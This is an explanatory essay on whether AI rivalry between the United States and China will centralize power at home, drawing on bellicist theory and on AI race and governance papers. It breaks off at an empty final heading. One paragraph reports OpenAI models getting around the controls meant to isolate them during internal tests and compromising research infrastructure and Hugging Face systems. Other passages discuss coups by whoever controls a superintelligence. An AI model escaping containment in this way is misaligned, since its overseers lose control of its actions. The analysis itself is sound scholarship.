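# Rivalry between states as a cause of centralized power over AI at home

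## How war is thought to have built states, and what AI rivalry adds

The bellicist thesis is that war and preparation for war caused the growth of the centralized modern state. Many historians and political scientists hold some version of it. They argue that European rulers who had to fight, or expected to, brought money, soldiers and legal authority under their own control, and that the offices they used to do this outlasted the wars. Competition over artificial intelligence (AI), above all between the United States and China, could have a similar effect. Governments that fear falling behind a rival may take greater control of AI within their own borders, which may in turn give them control of much else.

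Interstate rivalry is lasting competition between states that treat each other as threats, whether or not they fight. State capacity is a government's ability to tax, to administer and to enforce its decisions. Bellicist writers hold that war and rivalry caused much of the growth in state capacity since about 1500.

### Outside pressure and the inner shape of the state

The German historian Otto Hintze gave the argument its classic form in a lecture in Dresden on 17 February 1906, published in English as *Military Organization and the Organization of the State* and in Spanish as *Organización Militar y Organización del Estado* (2006). Hintze thought that conflict between nations had shaped history far more than class conflict, whose role was wrongly exaggerated by those who saw it as the only driving force. He argued that outside pressure had decisively shaped the internal structure of states.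 He also doubted the English philosopher Herbert Spencer's prediction that trade would gradually replace "military" societies, which had central despotism and state regulation of private life, with voluntary and self-governing "industrial" ones. Hintze observed that readiness for war had not declined over four thousand years, even though commerce had grown greatly.

Most of his evidence comes from continental Europe. In his account, the political order in the German territories and England around 1500 was fairly peaceable and geared more toward prosperity than military strength. A struggle between France and the Habsburg dynasty that lasted almost two centuries ended this on the continent. Cardinal Richelieu, chief minister of Louis XIII, broke the independence of the French provinces so that the crown could fight Spain and Austria. The Great Elector of Brandenburg fought his estates (assemblies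 of the privileged orders) over the upkeep of a standing army, and in the process united scattered territories, from Cleves in the west to East Prussia, into one state. He gives individual battles less weight than constant tension between the powers. Each power armed to stay independent, its neighbors armed in response, and absolute monarchy and the standing army developed together.

The armies had begun as private businesses, with colonels running mercenary regiments, until monarchs began to appoint the officers themselves and sent commissaries to oversee pay and supplies. The takeover was slow and incomplete. In the eighteenth century a French or Prussian captain still received a lump sum to run his company and recruited its men almost as a private affair. But in Prussia the military commissaries became the forerunners of the provincial police authorities, and former officers became provincial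 councillors and even ministers.

England, by contrast, developed no absolutism. Hintze explained this mainly by its being an island, which needed a navy more than an army, and he added that a fleet is of little use against an "internal enemy". After the Revolution of 1688, England's small standing army was lawful only as long as Parliament renewed its approval each year. On the continent, monarchs created armies to use against foreign powers, and those armies also made resistance to the monarchs at home impossible.

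Hintze's distinction between armies and fleets carries over to AI better than most of his lecture. A model that finds patterns in a rival's intercepted messages can find them in citizens' messages too. Such a system resembles an army because it can be used at home, whereas a model that only tracks submarines would resemble a fleet.

Hintze's lecture is one historian's interpretation, based on a handful of countries. By his own account, England had had self-government and a militia since the twelfth century, so these older institutions may explain some of the differences from Prussia that he credited to geography. Switzerland also fits his argument poorly, because there the constitution shaped the army. He attributed the country's lack of a standing army mainly to a federal political system that was incompatible with militarism.

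### How war leaves offices behind

Hintze described a pattern. The American social scientist Charles Tilly tried to specify the machinery. Much of the later research on the subject builds on his sentence of 1975, "War made the state and the state made war", as *External Threats, Political Turnover and Fiscal Capacity* (2020) points out. The fullest short statement of the mechanism is in Tilly's *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), an essay that grew out of work on France after 1600. In outline it runs like this:

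1. A ruler faces rivals who are arming, and has to match them or risk losing territory.
2. Arming takes men, weapons, food and lodging, or the money to buy them. The ruler has to get these from a population that would rather keep them.
3. Seizure works in the short run. Over the long run the ruler needs regular taxes and willing lenders, and therefore people who assess, collect, keep accounts and enforce. Tax agencies, treasuries, police forces and courts appear.
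4. Local lords stand in the way, because they have soldiers of their own and a claim on the same resources. The ruler destroys them, disarms them, or buys them off with offices and tax exemptions.
5. The war ends. The tax offices and courts stay, and they make the next war easier to pay for.

Tilly called what stays behind the "organizational residue" and held that, other things being equal, costlier activities leave a larger residue. In September 1522, after the loss of Milan, Francis I borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 percent to fund his war against the emperor Charles V. France's national debt stood at 300 million francs by 1595 and at about 3 billion, roughly eighteen years of royal revenue, by the death of Louis XIV in 1715. In Britain, taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. Debt and taxes rarely returned to their prewar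 levels. This is one form of the ratchet effect, in which government power grows in a crisis and afterwards falls back only part of the way.

The size of the state apparatus that war left behind also depended on the resources available to a ruler. Prussia was small and had to build an immense bureaucracy to support an army that could match those of its larger neighbors. Holland had a rich trading economy and needed only a small tax administration to raise high taxes from it.

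Tilly sorted what the agents of states do with organized force into four activities, each of which produced its own kind of institution:

| Activity | What it consists of | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|
| War making | Eliminating or neutralizing rivals outside the territory | Armies, navies and the services that supply them |
| State making | Eliminating or neutralizing rivals inside the territory | Lasting instruments of surveillance and control |
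| Protection | Eliminating or neutralizing the enemies of the rulers' clients | Courts and representative assemblies |
| Extraction | Acquiring the means for the other three | Tax and accounting offices |

In Tilly's account, protection differs from the state's other activities because people could use courts and assemblies to make claims on the ruler. Rulers could gain power through war, but when ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers conceded rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, and those concessions limited what later rulers could do.

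In this account, rulers wanted to beat their competitors, and modern national states were an unintended by-product. Power over AI could become centralized in the same way, through a licensing rule one year and a security requirement the next, without any official intending the combined result.

The essay's title refers to protection rackets. Tilly defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it. He thought many governments did much the same, since they commonly "simulate, stimulate, or even fabricate threats of external war". An official who asks for new powers because a rival state is about to win the AI race has an interest in making the race look close. The race may in fact be close, so this interest doesn't prove that the official is exaggerating.

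Tilly admitted that his essay contained few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name. He called the sequence idealized and warned against predicting the future of poorer countries in the twentieth century directly from Europe's past. Applying the mechanism to AI extends it much further than he did.

His later book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), asks why European states differed so much for so long before they came to resemble each other. It argues that the difference depended on the resources rulers could draw on. In coercion-rich regions, where there were few cities and most people farmed, rulers relied on force to get men and goods, and centralized absolutism followed; Russia is the standard example. In capital-rich regions, where there were many cities and much trade, rulers depended on merchants and bankers, and city-states such as Venice emerged. France and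 England combined force and capital, and this kind of state won out because it could field large standing armies and pay for them.

A 2013 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that the common summary of the book, "more war, more state", misreads it, because war can also weaken a central government, depending on class structure, military technology and relations with other states. In the early Middle Ages, for instance, rulers raised mounted warriors by giving them land, which dispersed the power the rulers were trying to centralize. In a possible modern equivalent, a government that obtains AI by giving companies contracts, sites for data centers and exemptions from regulation could end up with less control than it started with.

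### Three directions of centralization

Centralization can mean at least three shifts of authority, and they need not happen together. Hintze's history has an example of each.

- From private developers to government. The colonels lost their regiments to the crown. With AI, this would happen if a law forbade companies to release a frontier model (one among the most capable in existence at the time) before a government agency had tested it. Where government control over a company's decisions grows without government ownership, the term is soft nationalization.
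- From regional to national government, as when Richelieu subdued the French provinces. A federal statute that overrode the AI laws of individual American states would be a case.
- From legislature and courts to the executive. In Prussia between 1862 and 1866 the crown and parliament fought over control of the army and its budget, and the crown prevailed. An AI example would be a president who took charge of a private data center under emergency powers, without a vote in the legislature or a hearing in court. Emergency powers are those a government may use only, or more freely, after it has declared a war, a crisis or a threat to national security.

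A single measure can centralize power over AI in one way and limit it in another. If a legislature passes a detailed national AI law and gives the courts power to review how officials apply it, regional governments lose authority, but the executive gains little. Anyone who claims that rivalry "centralizes" AI therefore needs to specify who loses power and who gains it.

Corporate concentration is a separate process in which AI capability gathers in a few companies. If only three or four firms could afford to train a frontier model, capability would be highly concentrated even though no government had gained any authority. This might make a state takeover easier, because a ministry can supervise four firms more easily than four hundred. It might also make the firms too important for a government to oppose. European history offers precedents for both outcomes. The military entrepreneurs Hintze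 described became servants of the state. But in Venice and Holland, where protecting merchants mattered more than making war, Tilly found that oligarchies of the protected classes tended to dominate politics.

### What the AI rivals compete for

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) explains AI competition in terms close to Hintze's. Because no authority stands above states and they cannot count on help from others, governments rely on their own strength for security, and one state's rise alarms its rivals. AI matters to this rivalry because it could automate labor and so become the source of economic competitiveness, and because one side could use it to dominate the other militarily.

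The assets at stake include advanced chips, which carry out the calculations AI requires. Very few firms can make them, and the United States has used export controls to limit what China can buy. Computing power means those chips assembled in data centers, and the electricity to run them. A model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, are also an asset, and a thief who copies them gets the model without paying for the training. So are skilled researchers and engineers, who can move between companies and countries. Military uses of AI include intelligence analysis, cyberattack and target selection.

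The most urgent case for racing assumes that artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give its first owner a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which grants the premises of this case in order to criticize it from within, points out that it also requires governments to act rationally to secure their own survival and to be well informed about this advantage. A government unaware of the advantage would not have this reason to race. The pressure on domestic institutions therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe about a technology that does not yet exist in the form they fear, which is a less certain threat than the Spanish army was to Richelieu.

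AI rivalry also differs from early modern war in that the main competitors have so far not gone to war with each other. Hintze's argument still applies fairly well, because he put so much weight on permanent tension. *External Threats, Political Turnover and Fiscal Capacity* offers a formal version. In its model, a higher risk of foreign conflict can, under certain conditions, make civil war less likely, so the government expects to last longer and has more reason to invest in its ability to tax.

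Tilly's mechanism applies less easily to AI, because his rulers built tax offices to pay for armies. Private companies train most of the leading AI models, largely with money from investors and customers, and in those cases a government can benefit without first building a system to raise the money. If AI rivalry enlarges the state, it seems more likely to do so through export licences, secrecy rules, inspections and military contracts than through new taxes. These could still leave a lasting bureaucracy, though perhaps a smaller one than a mass army did.

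The same companies hold the weights and employ the people who know how to build the next model. Early modern rulers were in a comparable position with their hired regiments and took generations to get out of it. Unlike a regiment, weights can be copied overnight, so a laboratory with poor security may lose its country's lead to the rival. This gives the government a reason to intervene that has nothing to do with money.

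People draw four conclusions from these similarities and differences. Some expect AI rivalry to concentrate power at home much as war did, chiefly in the executive. Others think rivalry makes central control of AI necessary, because they doubt that private laboratories can keep dangerous systems safe or out of a rival's hands. A third group believes that countries with dispersed power compete better, because independent companies, universities and courts catch mistakes that a central office would miss, and that a government that keeps control to itself will fall behind. A fourth group thinks talk of a race helps companies more than the state, by bringing them subsidies, contracts and lighter regulation. These groups disagree about whether outside threats really have centralized states, whether rulers who need soldiers and taxpayers must share power with them, and whether governments give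 emergency powers back. They also disagree about what Washington and Beijing have done with AI up to December 2026. Someone who believes that threats centralize states, that AI will make governments less dependent on soldiers and taxpayers, and that governments tend to keep emergency powers will expect power to concentrate at home. Evidence of many contracts and waivers but few new controls would support the view that companies benefit most.

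## The view that AI rivalry will concentrate power at home

Hintze and Tilly explained how rivalry made states bigger and better at raising money and armies. People who expect AI rivalry to concentrate power at home often fear a worse outcome, in which a democracy trying to beat a rival loses effective courts, legislatures and elections, even if it wins.

### The garrison state

The American political scientist Harold Lasswell set out an early version of this fear in *The Garrison State* (1941). He described a society in which "specialists on violence" are the most powerful group because danger from outside never ends. Businessmen, whose skill is bargaining, had dominated the industrial countries, and he thought soldiers were taking their place.

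Lasswell's main premise was that bombers had nearly erased the difference between soldiers at risk and civilians safe at home, a change he called the "socialization of danger". When everyone is a target, the people who direct the fighting also have to think about factories, jobs, incomes and morale, and they judge every social change by its effect on fighting strength. He therefore expected the new rulers to be skilled managers and propagandists as well as officers.

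He predicted that most democratic institutions would disappear. Plebiscites, which let people show only unanimity, would replace elections. One party would have a legal monopoly, or there would be no parties. Any surviving assembly would meet briefly each year to hear ceremonial speeches and ratify the leadership's decisions. Economic, religious and cultural associations would lose their independence. Authority would thus become more centralized in all three directions at once. The rulers would keep talking about democracy and would use war scares to make people accept fewer consumer goods.

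In Lasswell's account, technology creates the danger but also limits the rulers. Machines reduce the value of unskilled labor, first in factories and then in war, and he expected rulers to treat unskilled workers worse as a result, to the point of forced labor. But a modern economy has thousands of specialized jobs, which give people different outlooks and some freedom. Workers can also easily sabotage an assembly line, so rulers have to keep up morale. Scientists and engineers can show by fairly impersonal tests that a new idea works, which would make a garrison state less rigid than the military states of antiquity. All of this depends on rulers needing many skilled people, so AI that could do the specialists' work would weaken these limits. Lasswell had little reason to consider that possibility in 1941.

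Lasswell called the garrison state probable but not inevitable. He noted that great powers had often given soldiers enormous authority in emergencies, but that this fell short of a garrison state because the authority was temporary and people had not come to accept it as normal. *Essays on the Garrison State* (1997) collects four of his essays on the idea. His predictions mostly failed for the United States. Nuclear missiles put American civilians in far more danger than bombers had in 1941, yet the country kept its elections, parties and Congress. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg attributes this largely to American suspicion of state power. Anyone who expects AI rivalry to centralize power in a way the Cold War didn't needs to identify something that has changed.

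### Superiority abroad and superiority at home

*The Manhattan Trap*, a December 2024 paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues against the proposal that the United States should race China to superintelligence with a crash program like the one that built the atomic bomb. The proposal assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would require AI to improve in a sudden leap, because rivals could match or disrupt slow progress. They add that AI would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a weaker state could otherwise still threaten to destroy American cities.

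If the system could do both, a few people would control it: one company, a project leader, or some part of the national security establishment. If it could overpower China's armed forces, they could use it to overpower the rest of the United States too, and a coup would be much more likely to succeed. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter restatement of the argument, lists the American military, the intelligence agencies and the police among the institutions that would be weaker than the system's controllers. Congress could still hold hearings and courts could still issue rulings, but nobody could make the controllers comply.

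This is awkward for supporters of a race, because many of them want the United States to win in order to protect liberal democracy from Chinese authoritarianism. They can't dismiss the feared system as science fiction without giving up their own reason for racing. *The Manhattan Trap* is much less of a problem for someone who wants a general technological lead over China and doubts that any AI will give a decisive advantage.

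The race also makes AI development faster and more secretive. Democracies want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would similarly need constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. Working out those principles takes time and public argument, and a race allows little of either. Tom Davidson studies how small groups might use AI to seize power. In an interview for ECPS, a European research center on populism, he doubts that democratic institutions can govern innovation that moves at machine speed (*Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*).

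The winning government might not stay in charge. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises the possibility of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence quickly subverts the existing political and military authorities. Power could end up with a laboratory director or a general rather than the president. That would concentrate power at home, but it would hardly be the growth of state capacity that bellicist writers describe.

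### Whether a republic could bound such power

The political scientist Daniel Deudney and his graduate student Devanshu Singh took up the constitutional question in a 2024 essay on superintelligence, public safety and republicanism, the tradition of limiting despotic power so that government serves the public interest. Republicanism usually relies on divided offices, elections and laws that bind the rulers. Deudney and Singh wrote that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this line in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* when they ask whether humans would remain in control at all.

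Christensen (2024), in *Why Isonomia Quarterly?*, introduced the essay to readers of the journal he edits as an account of how constitutional republicanism can help solve the problem of superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* cites the essay in support of a bleaker view, that although republics have limited despotic power before, superintelligence would be so powerful that effective limits hardly seem credible. The best remaining outcome, on this view, might be enlightened despotism.

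Republican methods look fairly promising for preventing a monopoly on superintelligence, but weak for governing one that already exists. The political economist Andy Hall explains in *The Enlightened Absolutists* that constitutions restrain rulers by leaving them worse off if they abuse power. His example is the Roman Republic as Polybius described it, where consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each check the others. This works only while each body can still hurt the others, and they couldn't hurt an office that alone controlled a superintelligence. A republic would therefore have to divide control in advance, for instance by requiring several independent bodies to approve the training of such a system and each of its major uses.

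### From a foreign threat to domestic use

Most people who hold this view expect any coup to follow a series of earlier steps, and they describe parts of that series. In the full sequence, a perceived threat leads to AI being treated as a matter of national security, then to secrecy, executive discretion and fewer developers, and finally to domestic use of the technology.

Whether a state races to build superintelligence depends first on what its leaders believe about the rival. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad and cares only about national survival, it will build. It would hold back if it put the Chinese risk below 10 percent. Rendall and colleagues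 find that a race narrative has become established in the United States, where a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan-style program in 2024, but that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, better information about China might be enough to keep the United States from racing, and so might inspections. In Katzke and Futerman's model, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1, so each state races only if it expects the other to.

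In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, whether or not they are right.

The next step is to treat AI as a matter of national security. Yusuf Mahmood did so for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which called new AI products "national security events". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how this framing turns questions with several reasonable answers into questions of national survival, and makes objections look like disloyalty or carelessness. But its main complaint is that the framing blocks regulation, and it finds that major AI companies adopted the same language when the government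 asked for comments on its AI plan. The framing could therefore leave companies freer without making the executive stronger. Officials would also have to use it to demand control for it to support the view that power will concentrate in the state.

The risk that a rival will steal the weights is a sound reason for secrecy. Mahmood observes that AI companies already keep their best models from the public because of the models' cyberattack capabilities. Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States could hide a superintelligence project from China, whose intelligence services could track the project's electricity use, supply chains and researchers. They still expect the project to go ahead without public input. Both are possible, since Soviet spies learned about the Manhattan Project while most members of Congress knew nothing of it. A government could avoid much of the problem by guarding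 the weights and publishing the rest, including who controls the system, what they may use it for and how it performed in safety tests.

Secrecy favors the executive because the executive usually decides who may see the secrets. A legislature cannot amend a program it does not know about, and a judge has trouble reviewing a decision without seeing the reasons for it. Legislators and judges with security clearances could remove this advantage, provided the law entitles them to the information and lets them stop the program. Officials who refuse or delay orders, or leak information, could also do so, at least until AI takes over their jobs.

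The same concern with security may also reduce the number of developers, because strict protection is expensive and easier to provide at one site than at ten. But *The Manhattan Trap* mentions two drawbacks: intense surveillance may put off the best researchers, and an enemy could destroy a single central project in one attack. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier but never at centralization, which is easier for an authoritarian system. The research organization Forethought has analyzed the case for a single national project in detail.

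If several developers survive, nobody has the monopoly that the coup argument assumes. A commenter on the essay *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* similarly objected that there might be many superintelligences, which could police one another. That would help only if different people controlled them, because several models under one agency's command would be little better than one.

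Finally, someone has to use the technology against the country that built it. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, governments, and free societies*, call one possible result a "despotic Leviathan", a state whose surveillance and control overwhelm society. They are just as concerned about an "absent Leviathan", in which private groups with powerful AI of their own leave the state with little legitimacy. Rivalry could push a country either way, depending on whether governments or companies hold the best systems. Laws against domestic use, or models that refuse illegal orders from anyone, might prevent a despotic Leviathan, but neither would do much to stop a group that can change the law and retrain the models.

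A sequence of six steps can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If each had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 26 percent; at 90 percent each, it would be about 53 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, and they leave out ways to skip steps. A company that built a superintelligence openly and without help from the executive could still reach the last step. The sequence is therefore useful for identifying where a democracy could intervene, but it is a poor guide to the total risk.

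### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 is a partial test of the step from superiority abroad to superiority at home. No dictatorship followed, and nobody who controlled the bomb used it to escape an election or a court. President Truman's party lost both houses of Congress in 1946. In the same year Congress passed a law that put nuclear weapons development under a civilian commission and set up a joint congressional committee to oversee it. The law did move some authority from private hands to government, because it also banned private ownership of the materials used in bombs.

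The test is imperfect because the United States may never have had a decisive advantage in the strict sense. Its stockpile was small in those years and might not have been enough to defeat the Soviet Union. Still, the episode shows that a weapon can frighten every foreign government without changing politics at home very much.

Holders of the view reply that nuclear weapons are no use for governing. A president who wanted to jail opponents, break a strike or collect an illegal tax in 1947 would have needed police, clerks and soldiers, any of whom could have refused. In Hintze's terms, the bomb was more like a fleet than an army. AI can do some of the work of governing, such as reading messages, sorting files, picking out suspects and deciding claims. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* notes that AI already mediates decisions in courts, policing and public administration. *The Manhattan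 Trap* adds that nuclear weapons need people to operate them, while a superintelligence could act on its own.

The reply is convincing about administration and surveillance but less so about force. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, in the October 2026 issue of the Journal of Democracy, points out that an autocrat with perfect surveillance still depends on people to make arrests, and they can shirk, disobey or defect. Another article in the same issue gives a reason to doubt this safeguard, since rulers can use the surveillance on their own officials and remove those who stall or leak. Together, the articles suggest that today's AI makes disobedience inside the state easier to detect, but that rulers still need people to obey them unless machines do the arresting and guarding too.

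A superintelligence might provide such machines, but a decisive advantage does not guarantee them. Suppose the advantage came from better missiles and missile defenses, which the superintelligence designed but thousands of engineers and soldiers had to build and operate. Those people could refuse to act against their own country, and the situation would be much like 1947. If the advantage came from cyberattacks and autonomous weapons that needed almost no staff, the same tools would work at home without anyone's cooperation. The inference from foreign to domestic superiority is therefore strong in the second case but doubtful in the first. *The Manhattan Trap* leans toward the second, because it treats autonomous action as central to superintelligence's military value.

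The political scientist James Fearon rejects the premise about foreign superiority. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, which can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks. An attacker also could not rehearse such a strike under real conditions. If he is right, the most urgent justification for the race fails, and Katzke and Futerman can no longer base their case for a danger at home on the racers' own assumptions. The danger could still remain, because citizens have no nuclear deterrent against their own government. A group might therefore need much less capable AI to dominate its own country than to dominate China.

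## The view that rivalry makes central control of AI necessary

Some people share Katzke and Futerman's fear that whoever controls a superintelligence could overpower the country that built it but, unlike them, want the American government in charge. They think that if a few people are going to hold such power anyway, those people should answer to voters rather than shareholders. They also doubt that private companies can keep China from getting their systems.

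### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in June 2024. In *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. The leading companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He didn't think the government would have to own the project, and compared the likely arrangement, which would amount to soft nationalization, to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

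Aschenbrenner presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also thought the project was the only sane option. He came close to saying that the danger of theft justified it on its own. In another chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he distinguished a model's weights from "algorithmic secrets", the techniques that make training work better. He estimated that stealing these techniques could be worth as much to China as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He thought stolen weights would matter most once AI could do AI research, because a country far behind could then use the copy to catch up. He argued that companies protect themselves too little because a precaution that slows one of them by 10 percent makes it fall behind its competitors, even if the country would gain from every company taking it. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably steal the weights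 even after an all-out private effort to protect them, if it made the theft its first priority, and that only something close to a government project would bring the chance below 10 percent. Such a project would cut its data centers off from outside networks, vet and monitor researchers, and restrict their freedom to leave.

*America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, takes the same view. It says that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier AI laboratory. Outsiders can hardly check this claim, because successful espionage usually stays hidden.

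A merged project could also pool computing power. If three companies with 100,000 chips each train similar models, they duplicate much of each other's work. One project with all 300,000 chips could train a larger model or finish sooner. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because companies also use their chips to serve paying customers, and because rival teams sometimes try different methods, one of which turns out to be better.

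Aschenbrenner wants a single chain of command in a crisis. He imagines that safety tests on a new model give unclear results, which might justify delaying the next training run by three months. At the same time, the government learns that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Separate companies would each fear losing ground by waiting. He doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up with such events. He isn't confident that a government project would handle them well either, but he expects startups to do worse.

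Aschenbrenner's argument about final authority matters most for politics at home. He expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon in existence, at least at first, and thinks a chief executive who commanded it could plausibly overthrow the government. He argues that Americans restrain their armed forces through courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders, which have lasted for centuries, and not by letting private companies keep nuclear arsenals. He says the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed at their first test. He probably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days.

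Aschenbrenner observes in a footnote that a chief executive planning a coup would not need the company's staff, because AI would already be doing most of their work. This points to a weakness in this argument, because a president or general who controlled the same AI could also do without many soldiers and officials, who would then protect the country less by refusing illegal orders. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's main officials, but he admits that hardly anyone has worked out how its checks and balances would function.

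### The call for a Manhattan Project

The idea had official support within months. Congress had created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. In the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, published that November, the Commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report, including Aaron Friedberg, who had argued that Americans' suspicion of state power kept the country from becoming a garrison state.

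The Commission's proposal left the work to private companies. Congress would give the executive broad authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for federal defense orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The executive would gain power at the expense of Congress, because it could choose contractors for years ahead, and of private buyers, because it could put its own projects first in the queue for chips.

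The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's publication about the AI race, objected that the Commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". Rendall and colleagues found that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which supports this objection. A crash program could also start a race if Beijing took it as proof of American intentions.

By late 2026 the government had become more involved in AI, but not in the way Aschenbrenner described. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, judged that by May 21, 2026 most of his forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but that most of his political forecasts were not. The AI companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private production, for the kind of project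 he described. In June the government took two leading models offline for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). On October 1, however, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, warned against overregulation and asked for closer collaboration with industry to counter China (Starks 2026, *National cyber director*).

Washington has not pooled the companies' chips either. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes a much smaller aim, a "compute roadmap" meant to give national security agencies enough computing power to run advanced AI. Aschenbrenner's deadline is not until the end of 2028, but so far he looks right that the national security agencies would take a close interest in frontier AI and wrong that they would want a single project.

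### Guarding the laboratories without merging them

The security argument does not require a merger. On November 30, 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. There is a good economic reason for this, since a company pays the full cost of guarding its weights but suffers only part of the harm if China copies them, so it will probably spend too little. The government could set standards, vet staff or guard data centers while the companies kept their models and continued to compete. Some authority would still move from private developers to government. If the president acted alone, it would move to the executive in particular, whereas a statute could give the same duties to an agency and require it to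 report to Congress.

Nobody knows whether even the government could keep model weights from foreign states. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that this would take unprecedented security, and notes that Soviet spies got into Los Alamos, the secret town of the Manhattan Project.

Weights may also be easier to protect than know-how. According to a report by RAND, an American research organization, a company can gather its weights in one place and lock them up, while its know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Aschenbrenner was more hopeful about protecting know-how. He thought that only dozens of people at a company need the key details of a given breakthrough, and that trading firms already keep secrets an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation. But if trading firms can keep such secrets, AI companies can probably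 protect much of their know-how too, which weakens the case for a government project.

China can also learn from American models without breaking into a data center. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee found, in a joint report on Chinese models, that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. This is usually done by asking a model many questions and training another model on the answers. Guarding the data center can't prevent this while the model is on sale to the public. A secret government project could prevent it, but only by keeping the model from American users as well. The committee's remedies include sharing information about threats and penalizing illicit extraction.

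The think tank IFP (2025) preferred to change the companies' incentives so that defending against foreign states made commercial sense. It suggested special computing zones at sites with existing energy assets, such as retired coal plants, and a federal official to work with industry on security. This would leave more independent developers than a merger would, though a company that depended on the government for land and power might be reluctant to oppose it.

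People also doubt the companies because of failures to contain their models. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI acknowledges that during internal cybersecurity tests its models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This supports Aschenbrenner's complaint that private laboratories lack the competence for what they are building. However, a government laboratory could have made the same mistake, and outsiders might never have heard of it. OpenAI proposes stronger public institutions that test models before release, which would let officials check developers without building models themselves.

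### Deference to the executive in emergencies

The wish for a single chain of command resembles an older legal argument about terrorism. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in emergencies. They start from the premise that a government that already uses its powers sensibly cannot make people safer without taking away some of their liberty. In an emergency, they argue, the right balance shifts toward safety, and someone has to judge how far.

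Posner and Vermeule think the executive is best placed to judge, because it has secret intelligence and can act within hours. A legislature has to debate first, and a judge sees one case at a time and little of the intelligence. Judges would correct some of the executive's mistakes, but they would also block some justified measures and delay others. Because delay does more harm in an emergency, judicial review then does less good and more harm than usual. Posner and Vermeule accept that the executive may err often, but think judges are unlikely to do better at the time. They reject the ratchet effect, which would otherwise be a strong reason against deference. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they added that politics and public opinion restrain modern presidents more than legal checks do.

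The argument for deferring to the executive fits some decisions about AI better than others. If a spy were copying a model's weights out of a data center, hardly anyone would want officials to wait for a hearing. But building AGI takes years, which is long enough for Congress to pass a law and for a judge to read classified evidence. Rivalry with China has no obvious end, so deference that people accepted for an emergency could become permanent. The executive also has less of an information advantage on AI than it had on terrorism, because AI companies know more than intelligence agencies about what their models can do, though the agencies may know more about China.

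Unified command can also make errors worse, since a fast decision is valuable only if it is right or someone can reverse it. In the same report where it called for a Manhattan-style program, the Commission warned that Xi Jinping's consolidation of personal authority had raised the risk of miscalculation, because it had become unlikely that anyone could dissuade him. An American president who ran a secret superintelligence project with a handful of advisers could have the same problem.

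### Amodei's intermediate position

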